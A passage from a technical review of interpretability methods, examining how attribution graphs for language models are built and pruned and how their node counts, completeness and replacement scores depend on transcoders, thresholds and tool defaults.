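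The published circuits don't show how large this effect is. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M are 64 times as wide as the activations, and those for Gemma-2-2B are eight times as wide, yet the Gemma circuit needs about five times as many nodes. The models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against an effect from splitting. For example, Gemma has about four times as many dictionaries, so a signal that persists from layer to layer can take up more nodes. A proper test would require training dictionaries of several sizes on one model and comparing the circuits for one task at equal faithfulness.

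A feature count also leaves out the dictionaries that define the features. Each of the 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M has about 33.6 million parameters, for a total of 638 million, or nine times as many as the model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* raises the same objection to the method in general, which needs three dictionaries per layer that together usually have more parameters than the model. Readers of a 100-feature circuit need these extra parameters to know what each feature is and when it is active, whereas the 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are already part of the model.

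## Measuring attribution graphs for single prompts

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. It starts with every feature active anywhere in that prompt, and researchers prune it until a person can read it. Its final size therefore depends on the prompt's length, the transcoder and the pruning threshold, as well as on the model.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse network that imitates all of the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

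$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training penalises reconstruction errors and active features, so only a tiny share of features are active at any token. A per-layer transcoder, the simpler alternative, writes only to the MLP output of its own layer.

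The largest CLTs have 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the 18-layer model ran with CLT features in place of its MLPs, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test left out easy predictions, where the original model was at least 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute for that prompt alone. They add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct, as a constant at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, and the input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph has four kinds of nodes:

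- active features, with a separate node for each token where a feature is active;
- the tokens of the prompt;
- error nodes, one per layer and token, for what the CLT failed to reconstruct;
- the most likely next tokens, which are the graph's outputs.

An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Token nodes and error nodes have no incoming edges.

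Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced circuits for single prompts in much the same way, using per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes and a pruning rule based on the whole graph.

The usual faithfulness test is uninformative for the full graph. Even a badly trained CLT would reproduce the model's output perfectly, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Researchers therefore need scores that measure how much of the graph runs through features.

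### Estimating the size before pruning

With the largest CLTs, an average of 88 features are active per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph for a ten-token prompt would have about 880 feature nodes in the 18-layer model and 2,350 in Haiku. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so its graph would also have 170 error nodes.

The number of edges grows much faster. A feature can receive an edge from any active feature in an earlier layer, at the same token or an earlier one. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ such pairs of tokens. If $n$ features are active at each token, each pair of tokens gives $n^2$ pairs of features, and in about half of these the source is in the earlier layer. The graph then has roughly

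$$\frac{n^2\,T(T+1)}{4}$$

edges between features. For Haiku, that is about 1.5 million edges on a ten-token prompt and 5.8 million on a twenty-token prompt. The estimate assumes that active features are spread evenly over the layers, but it agrees with the researchers' remark that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

As with sparse feature circuits, the sparsity of an attribution graph depends on whether it is measured against the active features or all possible ones. On a ten-token prompt, a pruned Haiku graph with 235 features would leave out 90% of the active feature nodes but more than 99.9999% of the 300 million possible ones.

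### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph according to how strongly each node affects the output, directly or through other nodes. A toy graph with one token, one error node, three features (P, Q and R) and one output shows how this works.

| Target | Incoming edges | Shares after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| P | Token +5 | Token 1 |
| Q | P +4, error +1 | P 0.8, error 0.2 |
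| R | Token +2, error −3 | Token 0.4, error 0.6 |
| Output | Q +6, R −2 | Q 0.75, R 0.25 |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This gives the shares in the last column, which form a matrix $A$.
3. Add up all the paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the sum over paths of every length is
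$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$
4. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, which $B$ contains, and keep the highest-ranked nodes up to 80% of the summed influence. If there are several outputs, weight each by its probability.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges that together cover 98% of the total score.

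In the toy graph, P affects the output only through Q, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The token has two paths to the output, one through P and Q (0.60) and one through R (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10).

| Node | Influence on the output | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.75 | 29% |
| Token | 0.70 | 56% |
| P | 0.60 | 79% |
| Error | 0.30 | 90% |
| R | 0.25 | 100% |

Pruning keeps Q, the token and P, because adding the error node would take the total past 80%. This leaves a single path from the token through P and Q to the output, and the edge rule keeps all three edges. If P also had a direct edge supplying 1% of the output's remaining input, that edge would make up about 0.3% of the total score, and the rule would delete it.

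Pruning removes feature R because its influence on the output is small, not because that influence is negative. It would keep a feature with a strong negative influence, whereas searches that maximise the logit difference tend to delete negative heads.

The 80% is a share of the influence summed over all nodes, and nodes on the same path each count towards that sum. In the toy graph, the three surviving nodes hold 79% of the summed influence, but the path through them carries only 60% of the influence on the output.

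Ameisen and colleagues call both thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. With these settings, pruning typically cuts nodes about 10-fold and edges about 500-fold, although the ratios depend on prompt length. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. By the estimate above, a 25-token Haiku prompt would start with about 5,900 feature nodes and 9 million edges, so these cuts would leave about 590 nodes and 18,000 edges.

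### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of the graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight given to nodes with more influence. Deleted nodes count as errors when researchers score a pruned graph.

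In the toy graph, the replacement score is 0.70 before pruning and 0.60 after, because the token's path through R no longer counts. Completeness falls from 0.88 to 0.83. Completeness is more lenient because it credits a node for inputs from features even if those features depend mostly on errors.

Ameisen and colleagues show how the node threshold changes the graph for one prompt, in which the model must complete an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group".

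| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The same prediction can thus have a graph of 27 nodes or 236. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, or 0.01 for about every two nodes, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04, or 0.01 for about every 25 nodes. The gain per added node falls steadily across the four rows, with no clear point at which the graph is finished.

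The type of transcoder can affect the replacement score much more than completeness. For a sentence that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph built from a CLT has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the graph built from per-layer transcoders has a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

Path length probably explains most of this gap. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, a path of $k$ steps traces about $0.8^k$ of the influence back to the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 for CLT graphs and 3.7 for per-layer graphs. The replacement scores should then be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, which are close to the reported scores. The path lengths come from other prompts, so the match is only approximate.

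Neither score is comparable with the faithfulness of a head or edge circuit, because both are calculated from the graph's edge weights, whereas faithfulness is measured by ablation. For example, a completeness of 0.87 is not equivalent to the name circuit's 87% faithfulness.

Matching the model's output more closely doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the method, further trained GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

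### What a node count leaves out

Error nodes can hide most of a computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request. The CLTs have a normalised error of 11.5% on MLP outputs in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku, and they are likely to do worse on text this unusual.

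The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to include the suppressed features, but by default it has nodes only for active ones. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Including every inactive feature would add millions of nodes, so they include only those they already suspect are relevant.

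Freezing attention removes another part of the computation. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head can predict "Sally". The attribution graph then shows edges from "Sally" features to the prediction, but not why the head attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model picked the option with the right year.

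A small graph is weak evidence of a simple mechanism. If the difficult part of a task is choosing where to attend, the graph may be small because that part is missing. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some of their graphs essentially useless.

The researchers also draw diagrams by hand that group similar features into single boxes. These diagrams are even smaller than the pruned graphs, and the researchers deliberately did not measure whether the selected parts are sufficient.

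### Whether cross-layer features skip real steps

A cross-layer feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the graph smaller. In one prompt, the model is given Zagreb and Croatia as an example and has to name the country that goes with Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replace the whole chain.

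The CLT may remove some steps that the model itself uses. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. This interaction does not appear in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT gives an unfaithful account of the mechanism.

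Their reply is partly practical. Merging duplicates saves the reader from grouping them by hand. It also makes the graph less fragile, because one missing feature in a long per-layer chain can prevent the reader from tracing the path further back.

They also tested the graphs' predictions by ablating features. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. In a separate test, they changed the activations in both the original model and its corrected copy and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, although their errors built up slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

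This is reasonable evidence that CLTs are no worse overall than per-layer transcoders. It doesn't settle the objection, since two models can respond similarly on average while one skips a particular step. Some tests are also easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an intervention will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the experiment measure the same linear effect. Only effects further along a path can really test the graph.

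The replacement score can't show whether a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips real steps either. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally score better than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters. But shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes, so a CLT could score better just because it skips real steps.

### Settings in open tools

Most later studies use open-source software, whose default limits affect the sizes they report. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. The graph for a confident prediction can therefore have a single output node, while the graph for an uncertain one has up to ten and also needs features that explain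 the alternatives.

The number of active features grows linearly with prompt length, so the library lets users limit how many it traces. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, comes from a fork of the original code and sets this limit to 7,500 feature nodes by default. At Haiku's rate of 235 active features per token, a prompt would reach the limit at about 32 tokens. For longer prompts, the graph's size before pruning reflects the limit instead of the prompt.

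*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the same library to study how models handle different languages. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it to measure how many features in a graph correspond to single neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that reads images as well as text. Their cutoffs differ in several ways from those of Ameisen and colleagues.

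| Source | Limit before pruning | Nodes kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Adaptive for some long prompts | 80% of influence | 98% of score |
| Hanna and colleagues (2025), example code | Set by the user | 80% of influence | 95% of score |
| *circuit-tracer* package | 7,500 features | 80% of influence | 98% of score |
| *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* | – | 80% of influence | 95% of score |
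| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 100,000 features | Three pruning strengths | – |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | – | – | Absolute weight above a fixed minimum |

Lowering the edge threshold from 98% to 95% raises the share of the score that pruning may discard from 2% to 5%. There are many weak edges, so this could remove a large share of the edges. Two graphs with the same node threshold can therefore have similar node counts but very different edge counts.

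The fixed minimum in the vision-language study has a different drawback, which it shares with ACDC's threshold τ. Its effect depends on the scale of the values it is applied to. More edges would pass the same minimum in a model with larger activations, whereas doubling every edge weight would not change which edges the percentage rules keep.

Studies also differ in which nodes they count. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts only features, excluding error nodes, token nodes and outputs. It finds that many of these features are closely equivalent to single neurons. In graphs for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with one of its transcoders, such features make up 63% of the feature nodes in the middle layers and 53% in the late layers. In early layers, the share is at most 33% for every transcoder tested, and it falls as pruning gets stricter. The pruning threshold therefore changes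 the mix of features in a graph as well as their number.

The raw size also depends on how sparse the transcoder is, which the person training it chooses. Lindsey and colleagues compared several combinations of sparse training and pruning. For a given final sparsity, graphs that used both had better replacement scores than unpruned or very heavily pruned graphs. They recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have. A 10-fold reduction from pruning is thus partly a result of training the transcoder with pruning in mind, and is weak evidence about how much of the model's activity is irrelevant to the prediction.

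More researchers can now make that choice themselves, because *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs with them. Two groups using the same model, prompt and pruning thresholds could still get graphs of different sizes if their CLTs have different numbers of active features.

The website Neuronpedia lets people build graphs without their own hardware, and users had made more than 7,000 by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote. Neuronpedia limited prompts to 64 tokens when it first offered graphs for Qwen3-4B. Published examples therefore tend to use short prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues list building graphs for prompts thousands of tokens long as an open problem.

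Neuronpedia also has a completeness score for the part of a graph that a user has grouped by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines the score as the share of incoming edges that come from grouped features, weighted by influence on the output. This partly fills the gap that Ameisen and colleagues left, but it still measures the graph's edges, not the behaviour of the original model.

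### Graphs with attention, and graphs for images

Some newer graphs include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use a method from the research group OpenMOSS and have both attention features and MLP features as nodes. For each attention feature, the tool also lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another.

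Such a graph could explain the "Aunt Sally" prediction much better than one with frozen attention. It also includes more of the model, so it may have more nodes for the same prompt even if the mechanism is no more complicated. A fair comparison with an older graph would count the MLP features separately.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in several steps. The model uses 1,024 positions for the image and 512 for the text, far more than in the short prompts above. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the whole image.

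Tracing every feature would take too long, so the software starts at the target and repeatedly expands the most influential features found so far. It stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one GPU. The size falls in three stages:

| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate node for each position | About 10,000 | – |
| One node per feature, all positions combined | About 900 to 1,000 | 270,000 to 410,000 |
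| After pruning at 80% and 98% | About 400 | Roughly 27,000 to 41,000 |

The final row follows from the reductions Mazur and colleagues report, about 2.4-fold for nodes and 10-fold for edges. Both are much smaller than the 10-fold and 500-fold reductions in language models, although the percentages are the same. Combining positions had already removed about nine tenths of the nodes, and the pruning rule here always keeps the error nodes.

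A node in the final graph can represent one feature at hundreds of positions, whereas Ameisen and colleagues would count each position separately. Combining positions can also hide opposite effects that cancel out, the same problem Haklay and colleagues found when they summed edge scores across tokens. The graph of about 400 nodes is useful for finding which features take part, but its size is not comparable with that of a language model's graph.

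### From one prompt to a whole task

Graphs for different prompts can have few features in common, even when the model does the same task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit of seven heads and four MLPs for this task. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 are active per token, and built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The prompt has about ten tokens, so the graph would start with about 800 feature nodes.

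For closer study, Goodfire took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs, which gives 160 features before removing duplicates. This total follows entirely from the choice of 16 and ten, so it does not measure how many features the task needs.

Some of these features are very specific to the prompt. One affects the prediction only when the last two digits of the starting year are between 6 and 14, where it favours end years from about 10 to 30. A prompt with the starting year 1780 would need other features. The component circuit uses the same eleven parts for every starting year, so comparing its size with that of a graph for 1711 would confuse a general mechanism with a single use of it.

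Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with predictions of the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with this word and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Features also tended to become more specialised as the CLT got larger. Keeping only the features that recur in every graph would therefore leave out the step that produces the word.

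Counting features across many problems gives a much larger number. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 possible problems and kept features that were active on at least ten. They list 2,931 features as prominent in the 18-layer model. Restricting the analysis to this set made most of the connections interpretable, but the set is still many times larger than the number of nodes in a typical pruned graph, even though the task has a very simple rule.

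Across all text, the connections are much harder to interpret. The features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could remove some of this interference by favouring pairs that are often active together, but this also hides cases where one feature consistently suppresses another. They describe their published circuits as partial accounts of the model's computation, because of the error nodes and the features left out of the diagrams.

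Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour and to monitor reasoning that models do not write out.
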